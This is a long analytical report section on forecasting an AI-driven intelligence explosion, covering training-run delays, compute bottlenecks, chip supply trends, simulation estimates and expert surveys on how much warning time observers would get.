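AI can improve AI through several loops of very different lengths. An agent can rewrite its scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. A better method for the main training run takes months to improve AI, because someone has to train a model with it first. Ord estimates that developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades.

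Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else changes. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffolding may get somewhat better, but the model inside stays the same. He thinks AI could shorten any of these loops by a substantial factor, but that each would then reach some minimum time.

If each round takes at least some minimum time and improves AI by the same proportion, the rise and fall in growth that Ord expects has four phases. Growth is exponential at first, at a human pace, then speeds up as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again at a much higher rate, until progress plateaus.

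On these assumptions, the minimum round length sets the top speed. The pace can rise only as much as the rounds shorten, so going from 2× to 10× requires rounds a fifth as long. For a company with four-month rounds, that means about 24 days. If it could not get below a month, its pace would level off at 8×. This limit is reassuring only if the gain in each round stays the same. Ord doesn't claim that it must, and better researchers might well make bigger improvements each time.

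### Whether retraining would hold up the loop

The main training run is the most obvious candidate for what sets the minimum length of a round. If each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and training that successor takes months, each round must take at least that long. Chan and colleagues think long training runs could limit the rate of progress even if the improvement from one generation to the next keeps growing.

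Eth and Davidson reply that some improvements need no long training run, such as better scaffolding, better prompts and fine-tuning, which is a short period of extra training on an existing model. They add that developers might also find ways to modify parts of a finished model directly, or move to a kind of AI that needs less training. Developers would have a strong incentive to look for such methods if retraining became the bottleneck.

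Even if each new model did need a full training run, the runs could get shorter. In Eth and Davidson's example, a run takes two months and AI researchers make training 30 times as efficient. The company could use a factor of 3 to shorten the run to about 20 days, and the remaining factor of 10 to make the model more powerful. Companies already choose run length based on things like the price of chips and the value of finishing early. During an explosion, a model would be out of date soon after it was finished, so companies would have more reason to choose short runs.

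The reply about shorter training runs seems stronger than the one about scaffolding and prompts, since Ord expects short loops like those to stop yielding gains. But even the stronger reply shows only that runs could become much shorter. Eth and Davidson suggest that run length could eventually approach zero, which Ord finds very unlikely. They also concede that the question is open, because the methods that avoid long runs might all fail, and continued progress might require runs that don't keep getting shorter.

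*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's work, estimates how much retraining delays acceleration. It starts from a fully automated loop in which software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole loop to run twice as fast, training time also has to halve. The company can halve it by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

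The delay matters more when the loop is very strong. If the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of efficiency, the extra doubling makes acceleration take twice as long. The calculation also assumes the company can spread training across its chips well enough to finish in half the time. If it can't, the delay is longer.

Forethought's spreadsheet model gives much longer delays. It assumes that when automation arrives, software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and training runs still take 100 days. With middling returns, accounting for training time raises the time until the model reaches infinity from 5 months to 16. If training runs have come down to 30 days, it rises only to 10 months. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in less than 10 months unless runs last a month or less when it begins, or improvements that need no retraining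 are large.

The two estimates differ because the first assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, while the spreadsheet starts with a sudden jump to full automation. Such a jump would leave the least warning time if retraining took no time, so the delay from retraining helps most in that case. A developer could lose this protection by shortening its training runs before the jump, and it would have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

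### Two cases that start from a pace of 2×

Suppose a company has just finished a four-month round that brought as much progress as eight months used to, a pace of 2×. Each new system is a better researcher than the last, so each round brings 1.5 times as much progress as the one before. In one case every round takes four months, and in the other each round is 20% shorter than the last. These numbers are illustrative, but four months is plausible for a round that includes a large training run.

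| Round | Progress it brings, in months at the old rate | Pace if rounds stay at 4 months | Length if each round is 20% shorter | Pace if each round is 20% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just finished | 8 | 2× | 4 months | 2× |
| 1st | 12 | 3× | 3.2 months | 3.8× |
| 2nd | 18 | 4.5× | 2.6 months | 7× |
| 3rd | 27 | 6.8× | 2 months | 13.2× |
| 4th | 40.5 | 10.1× | – | – |

With four-month rounds, the company completes a round at a pace of 10× after four rounds, or 16 months. If each round is 20% shorter than the last, it takes three rounds, or 7.8 months. Shortening the rounds this way saves only 24 days at first, but it cuts the warning window by more than half.

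The case with shrinking rounds also meets both of Ord's conditions. All its future rounds together take 16 months, so the company's capability would become infinite in the same month that the other company reached 10×. Infinite capability is unrealistic, but the 7.8-month figure does not depend on it. If no round could be shorter than two months, capability would never become infinite, and the company would still reach 10× in 7.8 months because none of the three rounds it needs is that short. With a minimum of three months, reaching 10× would take four rounds and about 12 months. A minimum round length therefore adds warning time only if rounds shrink to that minimum before the company reaches 10×.

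### How few readings there would be

Nobody can measure how much better the next system is until a round ends. With four-month rounds, observers get three readings before the one that shows a pace of 10×. With shrinking rounds, they get only two before a reading that already shows 13×. Any delay in publishing the results leaves outsiders with even fewer readings.

Some readings would also be ambiguous. METR's best estimate at Anthropic was 2×, with a range of 1.3× to 3×. With the same precision, the true value behind a reading of 3.8× could be anywhere from 2.4× to 5.6×, which overlaps with the range for 2×. In the shrinking case, the first reading whose range is entirely above 3× is 7×, two months before the end. With four-month rounds, it is 6.8×, four months before the end.

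Observers would get more readings if progress came in smaller steps. If each round brought the same eight months of progress but was 20% shorter than the one before, the pace would pass 10× after eight rounds, which would take 13 months. That window is shorter than with four-month rounds, but observers would get seven readings before the final one instead of three.

Li and colleagues calculate how much the size of the steps matters. In their model, an observer watches improvements arrive and has to decide whether they are coming at a steady rate or faster and faster, with at most a 5% chance of error either way. The times in the table are averages, and "time left" means the time until efficiency becomes infinite:

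| Gain in efficiency from each improvement | Improvements the observer has to see | Time until the decision | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twofold | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 months | 0.3 months |

When each improvement is large, the observer needs to see fewer of them, but they arrive so far apart that most of the window has passed by the time the observer decides. Real observers would do worse, because the one in the model knows the starting rate and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that an observer who didn't know the starting rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements.

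A developer can see small improvements to its algorithms as its researchers find them, while outsiders mostly see finished models. Acceleration could therefore be visible inside a company many months before it was visible outside. Small improvements are imperfect evidence, since some that work in small tests fail in large models, but waiting for finished models could use up most of the warning time.

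Large steps also remove a less formal kind of warning, the smaller failures that people can learn from. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord observes that people had weaker versions of cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. If five years of AI progress happened in one year, it could skip the failures that would otherwise lead to regulation or better safety work. In the case with four-month rounds, the last step brings more than three years of progress. Ord thinks an explosion probably won't happen, but he finds the possibility credible.

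He suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the later stage in which models are trained on problems with checkable answers. These times would be easier to report than the pace, which depends on a guess about how fast research would have gone without AI. Developers already know when their training runs start and finish, and a fall from 4 months to 3.2 would show up in those dates. Runs can also get shorter for other reasons, such as a company buying more chips, so a single short run would prove little, but several in a row, each producing a better model, would be a serious warning sign.

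## Software-only progress and progress that waits for chips

If better software is enough to keep AI research accelerating, the warning time could be about a year, and most of the evidence would stay inside a few companies. If research has to wait for more chips, the warning time could be several years, and anyone able to count chip shipments or photograph building sites could follow the progress. Nobody knows which is right, and the main attempt to answer this from data gave two opposite results.

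### Three feedback loops and their delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three ways AI could speed up its own progress. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them, so that the same factories turn out better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do the mining and construction needed to build more chip factories.

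| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it would accelerate by itself | Room for improvement | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Trillionfold | Released models and whatever companies disclose |
| Chip technology | Months to bring new technology into factories, then up to a year to print a new stock of chips | 65% | Millionfold | New chip designs, equipment orders, computing power per chip |
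| Chip production | Years to build a factory | 80% | 100,000-fold | Building sites, power connections, number of chips shipped |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill say their probabilities and limits are very rough. The probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation and conflict. The one-year figure for chips comes from Nvidia's AI revenue, which had been doubling about every 12 months. At that rate, factories need about a year to make as many chips as already exist, although they can start making a new design within weeks.

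In the earlier example, the pace rose from 2× to 10× in four rounds of four months each, or 16 months in total. The same four rounds would take four years if each had to wait a year for a new stock of chips, and 12 years if each had to wait three years for a new factory.

The software loop will probably start first. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff do it. Chip specialists tend to pass their knowledge from person to person and must run experiments in the physical world. Chip production also needs capable robots, which have been slow to develop.

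Progress could then follow several paths. In a "gradual" scenario, AI progress accelerates only once all three loops are running, starting from about the pace of 2020–2024. In a "bumpy" one, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst and then slows, and the hardware loops drive progress later. In a "rapid" one, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting technology shortens the delays in making chips, so there is no noticeable lull.

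In the bumpy scenario, an observer who saw software progress slow down might wrongly conclude that the danger had passed, even though the slower loops had yet to start. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chip technology together, and at about 90% for all three loops.

### Ten times the labour on the same chips

The main objection to a software-only explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. If companies respond to chips becoming 1% cheaper relative to wages by using 2% more computing power per researcher, σ is 2.

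When σ is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, for example by designing experiments more carefully. When it is below 1, they can do so only up to a point, after which adding more researchers achieves almost nothing. When it is 0, labour and computing power are needed in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, so more of one is useless without more of the other.

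Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies a standard economic formula to this question. If labour and experiment compute start with equal weight, and compute stays fixed, the formula is:

**pace of software progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ**

Labour and pace are both multiples of their starting values. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the Cobb-Douglas function that Cotra used, and the pace is the square root of labour. The results for several values of σ are:

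| σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Labour needed for a pace of 10× | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | Impossible | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | Impossible | 2× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 810 times | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 100 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 25 times | No limit |

With ten times the labour, the cases from 0.5 to 2.58 differ by less than a factor of three. An early speed-up would therefore be weak evidence of whether a shortage of chips would stop it later, especially if the measurement were as imprecise as METR's at Anthropic.

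A mild bottleneck would also do little to keep the pace below 10×. Forethought's illustration uses a ρ of −0.2, or a σ of 0.83. That would cap the pace at 32×, but 810 times the labour would still raise it to 10×. A fully automated company might have that much labour if it could run millions of artificial researchers. With equal weights, σ has to be below about 0.77 to keep the pace under 10× however much labour is added.

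The equal weights are an assumption about how short of labour companies are today. If a company had today's chips but only ten researchers, its managers would calculate, using equal weights and a σ of 0.5, that no amount of extra talent could more than double their pace. That limit would be far too low, because ten people could not keep all those chips busy with useful experiments. If today's companies are also short of good researchers, the highest possible pace is above the figure in the table.

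Other assumptions make the table too optimistic. Automated researchers also run on chips, so they would compete with experiments for a fixed stock. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that a larger workforce helps only if the research can be split into separate tasks and the results combined. Standard growth models assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds progress by the same proportion, however many there are already.

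### Whitfill and Wu's two answers

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the companies responded by using far more computing power per employee, that would suggest that computing power and researchers can easily replace each other.

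They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, wages from financial statements and job postings, and computing costs from the rental prices of chips. They had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for experiments as for training. That ratio came from a news report on OpenAI's 2024 spending.

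They then analysed the data in two ways. The first treats computing power as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour can easily replace chips. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and counts how many of these a company could run. This gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. A σ of 0 would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

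The same history can support both answers. Suppose the price of computing power falls to a tenth while the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, so an experiment as big as a frontier training run costs ten times as much as before. Suppose also that companies spend a growing share of their budgets on computing. If computing power is what matters, that growing share is buying something that has become cheaper, which suggests that it can replace labour. If large experiments are what matter, companies are spending more on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that they cannot do without it.

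The two answers have very different consequences for a fully automated loop on fixed chips:

- **σ above 1.** The usual condition applies, and progress accelerates if r is above 1.
- **σ equal to 1.** Labour counts only in proportion to its weight. If the weights are equal, r has to be above 2, which is higher than all of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates.
- **σ below 1.** Progress can keep accelerating only if each advance makes the next one easier to find. A fixed number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

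These conditions are for acceleration that continues indefinitely. If σ were 1, a company with 100 times the labour could still reach a pace of 10× before slowing down.

Neither estimate is reliable. The assumed ratio of research to training compute might be far off, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. An error of the same size every year would not affect the estimates, because the method relies on changes over time. But if the ratio has changed, Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that both estimates could be wrong. The second is more vulnerable, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments a company can run never changes.

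The first answer also depends on the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power differently. They describe these results as similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would rule out endless acceleration, though with equal weights the pace could still rise above 300×. The second answer stays close to 0 or below it in every check.

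Both are also co-authors of Cunningham's later paper, which calls their findings inconclusive. That judgment seems right. The study is most useful for showing that the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier models.

### Whether experiments have to keep growing

If a test at a thousandth of full scale is as informative as a full-sized one, a company can run a thousand tests with the computing power that one full-sized test needs. But a fixed advantage like this does not remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's second model, because the number of tests still stops growing when the supply of chips does. To remove it, researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. Automated researchers might do so, but there are no data on this yet.

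Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's analysis, accepts that compute could become a bottleneck but doubts that it would matter before research had sped up about tenfold. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, list several ways around a chip shortage. Better software could reduce the computing power each experiment needs, researchers could switch to methods that need less of it, and they could find some improvements without running experiments. The first is the weakest reply to Whitfill and Wu, because more efficient software also lets companies train larger frontier models, and experiments would then have to grow to match.

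Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who are sceptical of a software-only explosion, argue that AI progress has depended on growing supplies of computing power and data as well as on ideas. They think a company with millions of automated researchers would soon run short of computing power and data.

Chips could hold back progress even if experiments used no compute, because some better algorithms help only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the initial training on text have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme model they use to illustrate the problem, better algorithms help only until their efficiency matches the amount of training compute. A company with 100 units of training compute would gain from raising its algorithms' efficiency to 100, but raising it to 1,000 would bring no further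 gain until the company had more chips.

Most calculations of the time left ignore these limits. Tadepalli's recent model of automated research, for example, leaves out experiment compute, which Tadepalli warns could still be a bottleneck. Such calculations are best read as estimates of the shortest time left for a given value of r.

### How the software and hardware loops combine

A shortage of chips could stop a software-only explosion without ruling out a broader one. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others. Better software speeds up chip design, for instance, and better chips speed up software research. More productive AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong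 enough to overcome diminishing returns.

Loops that are too weak to cause an explosion separately can therefore cause one together. Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to derive a condition for a simpler case, in which the strengths of three loops have to add up to more than 1. Suppose that the software loop has a strength of 0.7. AI also earns money that pays for larger training runs and more data, which adds 0.2, and for more experiments and automated researchers, which adds another 0.2. The total is 1.1, so progress accelerates, even though the software loop would have faded by itself. (These strengths are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.)

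In a simple simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, AI does all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years. The researchers do not present this as a detailed forecast, and infinite growth is a mathematical end point with the same problems as the earlier ones. The simulation still suggests that slow automation of chip design and production might not prevent an explosion. The researchers also find that tasks AI cannot yet do need not prevent one, if AI takes them over fast enough.

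The economic loop is slower than the software loop because money must first be used to build factories and data centres. It also depends on public consent in a way that better training algorithms do not. At least 20 American data centre projects fell through in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### How fast computing capacity is growing

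Outsiders can already follow the hardware side fairly closely. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some signs of a further slowdown have appeared, but they are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between generations of chips.

These rates show no sign of an explosion in chip supply. If software could improve only as fast as the supply of chips allowed, and returns stayed constant, sustaining 10× the current pace of progress would require chip capacity to double ten times as fast as it does now, or about every 27 days. Chip factories take years to build, so this would require transforming the whole industry, and outsiders would see the construction long before the chips arrived.

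Figures for a single site or supplier can mislead, though. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so the largest sites are growing somewhat faster than total additions. Individual suppliers can grow faster still. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. At that rate, shipments would grow 16-fold in a year, but the industry as a whole grew much more slowly.

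The Broadcom figures show that public data can separate the two hardware loops. The number of chips rose by about 65%, which is growth in production. Total computing power doubled, so the average chip must also have become about 20% more powerful through better technology. If AI were speeding up chip design, computing power per chip should start to rise faster than its past trend, even with no new factories.

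Shortages of power and money could slow this growth. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, capital spending by five of the largest technology companies would overtake the cash from their operations. They would then have to rely more on borrowing, savings or investors. If AI progress depends on chips, it could slow down for several years before any feedback from AI had time to speed it up.

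### Naam's case against a runaway loop

Naam (2026) argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Ramez Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist who predicted the fall in the price of solar power, expects AI to keep improving extremely fast compared with other technologies, but he disputes the idea that it will suddenly run away.

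He argues that each step requires exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up their present pace. He also argues that real research is harder than it looks from benchmarks, and that impressive benchmark results bring sharply diminishing returns.

Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. The threshold is a 15% gain in research productivity per index point, and Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop fell short of it by less than a factor of two. If Naam's gap of five to ten times applies to the same threshold, each point adds only 1.5% to 3%. Research would then have become 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over the 16 points for which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain.

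A gain of 1.3 to 1.6 times is plausible, since it is close to the figure implied by OpenAI's survey of its researchers. Naam's estimate therefore depends largely on whether people at AI companies greatly overstate how much AI helps them, and there is good reason to think they overstate it somewhat.

Naam's claim that progress shows no signs of acceleration has held up less well. He published it on September 27, 2026, less than six weeks before METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. But that doubling does not prove that the loop can sustain itself. Naam also says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

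### Telling the two kinds of progress apart

If progress kept accelerating even when the supply of chips could not grow any faster, that would be strong evidence that labour matters more than computing power, according to *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, an essay on an online forum. It would also be strong evidence if universities and other groups with few chips kept making major discoveries, or if methods from small projects kept working in large ones. Faster coding would be a weaker sign, because research taste is likely to be the main limit once AI can do all the coding.

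The first test already gives weak evidence that software led Anthropic's acceleration after October 2025. Worldwide additions of computing capacity have grown at a fairly steady rate since 2024, so a global surge in chips cannot explain the acceleration. But one company can expand much faster than the industry, and Anthropic's site with Amazon in New Carlisle, Indiana, is among those that have held the record for the largest AI data centre. Without figures for Anthropic's own chips, we can't rule out that they caused the acceleration.

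Passing such tests would not rule out a later software explosion. A commenter on the essay argues that one might begin only when AI systems can expand some mental ability that humans have never been able to expand, such as learning from very few experiments. If so, a model's failure to start an explosion shows only that its abilities were not enough. The essay replies that the first AI systems to do research will probably work much like a large human workforce, so the returns to their research should still be informative.

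The two kinds of progress would look very different to anyone watching for them:

| | Software-only progress | Progress that waits for chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a pace of 2× to 10× in the examples | 13 months with r at 1.5, or 7 weeks if the pace first jumps eightfold | 4 years with one-year rounds, or 12 years with three-year rounds |
| Earliest signs | AI doing more of the research, shorter training runs, faster gains in efficiency | Orders for chips and equipment, new factories, power connections |
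| Who can see them | Mainly company staff, and outsiders with special access | Anyone who follows the industry |
| Easiest mistake | Waiting for public models to confirm the acceleration | Mistaking ordinary demand for a feedback loop |

Chip shipments and power use are useful signs only for the slower kind of progress, which waits for new chips. A company can move chips from customers to research without changing its orders, shipments or power use. Outsiders know how sharply OpenAI shifted its research compute towards AI coding only because the company announced it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. They suggest requiring companies to report how far computing power is limiting their progress, which would help governments judge whether they had years or only months to prepare.

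## Estimating the range of outcomes by simulation and by survey

Any single forecast of the time left depends on several guesses. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of values for each guess, ran the calculation many times with values drawn at random, and counted how often progress became very fast. Others have surveyed forecasters and AI researchers. The simulation's results roughly match what the AI researchers expect full automation to lead to, but forecasts of when it will arrive differ by decades.

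### How the simulation works

The model starts when a company deploys AI that can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on, the company's stock of chips stays the same and nobody slows the work down to check that it is safe.

The model counts everything that improves AI, apart from chips, as software. An improvement doubles software if it is as useful as having twice as many AI researchers. Davidson and Houlden assume that software defined this way had recently been doubling every three months. Each run of the model then goes as follows:

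1. Divide three months by the initial speed-up from full automation. This gives the length of the first doubling.
2. Multiply that length by 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software can't improve any further.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The second step is the growth equation in another form. The third step keeps the pace finite, because r eventually falls below 1.

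With every input at its median, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the second takes about 3% less time. Software progress starts at 8 times its old pace and peaks at about 10.5 times after less than five months, when r falls below 1. By the end of the year it has slowed to about 5 times the old pace.

### Where the inputs come from

The initial speed-up ranges from 2× to 32×, with a median of 8×. Surveys of AI researchers suggested 10×, 21× or 28×, depending on the question. A simple economic model gave 15×, because having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI would already have found some of the easy improvements.

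They reached their median for r by adjusting Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition five times:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI researchers smarter | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
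| Easy improvements run out before full automation | 1.2 |

The range for r is 0.4 to 3.6. The initial speed-up and r both have log-uniform distributions, so an initial speed-up between 2× and 4× is as likely as one between 16× and 32×, and r has a 58% chance of being above 1.

The distance to the limits of software is the most speculative input. Davidson and Houlden suppose that training the first fully automated researcher takes 10^28 calculations, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. On these figures, software could improve 10,000-fold, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They widen this estimate to a range of two to six orders of magnitude.

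They then list ways to learn more efficiently than a brain, such as studying for longer than a human lifetime, using better teaching material, and sharing knowledge directly between copies. Together these come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top figure to 10 because it seems extremely high and some gains might overlap. The total distance is therefore 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent rate.

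The last input, λ, ranges from 0.15 to 0.6. Its median is only 0.3 because researchers duplicate each other's work and depend on experiments.

### The results

Davidson and Houlden report how often their simulation runs produce several years of progress in a short time. They measure progress against the recent pace of AI overall, and they attribute half of that pace to software. Three years of progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvements.

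| Progress | Average pace | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years within one year | 3× | about 60% |
| At least 3 years within four months | 9× | about 40% |
| At least 10 years within one year | 10× | about 20% |
| At least 10 years within four months | 30× | about 10% |

The unrounded figures are 57%, 41%, 18% and 12%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, and ChatGPT. In this scenario, a jump of that size would start from AI that already matches human experts at AI research.

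The feedback loop matters most for the extreme results. An average pace of 30× from software alone requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before. The initial speed-up never exceeds 32×, so all the runs in the bottom row must have accelerated further after full automation.

### Which input matters most

Davidson and Houlden show what happens when one input changes at a time, but they do not rank the inputs. Their update rule makes a rough ranking possible. With everything at its median, it gives about four years of progress in the first year after full automation. Moving one input to either end of its range changes that as follows:

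| Input | Range | Years of progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1 to 11 |
| Initial speed-up | 2× to 32× | 1 to 7 |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 orders of magnitude | 3 to 5 |
| λ | 0.15 to 0.6 | 4 at both ends |

The most important input is r. When r is 3.6, software makes about ten years of progress in three months and then reaches its limits. When it is 0.4, the early burst fades so quickly that the year brings no more progress than a normal one. The distance to the limits has little effect on a typical run, but it caps the extreme ones, because no run can make ten years of progress if software has only six years of improvement left.

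### What the probabilities say about a warning window

The simulation is more useful for estimating whether AI progress would reach an end point than for estimating how long that would take. If the end point is a pace of 10×, the closest result is an average of 9× over four months, which has a probability of about 40%. In the median run, overall progress peaks at about 5×.

The simulation begins at full automation, so it cannot estimate the length of a warning window that starts earlier. At the median initial speed-up, the overall pace jumps straight to 4×, so anyone waiting for 2× would get no warning except from earlier events. The probabilities also assume that full automation happens.

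Holding computing power fixed makes the results too low if companies keep adding chips, and assuming that nobody pauses makes them too high if people slow the work down.

One variant does include the approach to full automation. AI's boost to software progress starts at 10% and grows steadily for five years. If it ends at 8×, it passes 2× after about eight months, which leaves more than four years before full automation. This long warning depends on the five-year period, which Davidson and Houlden chose to match how long they thought computing power could keep growing quickly. The variant also gives a 32% chance of ten years of progress within one year, up from 18%, probably because it uses a higher r and more distant limits.

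### Limitations and criticism

Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers." The model assumes progress follows smooth trends, so it leaves out a radically new kind of AI and the possibility that present methods stop working soon after full automation. They think it therefore underestimates the chance of very large and very small explosions. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models changed the results by no more than two percentage points.

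Critics have objected most to the limits on software. The paper's guess is that basic improvements to the brain's way of learning could be worth a factor of 3 to 30, and one reader asked why the figure could not be 300 or three million. Known physical limits hardly constrain the figure. Davidson agreed that this was the least grounded part of the estimate, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. When he raised the top of the range by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

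Another reader pointed out that much past progress came from training on text already on the internet, which companies can do only once. The model counts data as software and assumes that more researchers will keep finding or producing it. Davidson agreed that this is one of the model's biggest weaknesses.

Both criticisms seem right. Wider limits would mostly add to the extreme results, while a shortage of useful data could stop an explosion early. The 60% figure is therefore more sensitive to a data shortage than to wider limits.

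### METR's forecasting study

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 "superforecasters," people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

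The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR also asked how the answers would change if AI passed certain tests:

- **Month-long research projects.** If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects of this length, the medians would be 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters.
- **Day-long research tasks.** Beating people on a benchmark of such tasks would change little, since many forecasters already expected it by 2027.
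- **Replacing researchers.** If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider threefold acceleration more likely than not. Some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

The month-long projects would be the most useful warning sign for someone who starts out doubtful, because they more than double the superforecasters' estimate but hardly affect the experts'.

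The superforecasters and experts disagreed much more about the consequences. They estimated the chance of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The median superforecaster put each below 0.5%, and the median expert above 18%. A gap remained even when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

METR describes the results as only suggestive. The sample was tiny, only one of the experts had a doctorate in computer science, and participants seem to have understood the question in different ways.

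### Interviews with AI researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each. Eleven of the 25 were current or former researchers at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The questions covered how AI would speed up research, whether to expect an intelligence explosion, which milestones would reveal one, and what to do about it.

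Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. They disagreed about the obstacles. Most researchers at the companies saw a fairly clear route, while academics more often expected major difficulties. Participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Fifteen distinguished having good ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

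Only two participants clearly rejected the premise that AI could improve itself in this way, although doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. Twenty participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

The answers about milestones bear most directly on warning time. Participants mentioned coding ability most often, in eight interviews. Others suggested watching for AI that makes researchers ten times as productive, or for companies that stop releasing their best models. But one participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself.

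Some of these signs might never be public. Field and colleagues report in their summary that 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep such models for internal use, but their more detailed count is lower. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, half expected this and a fifth expected public release.

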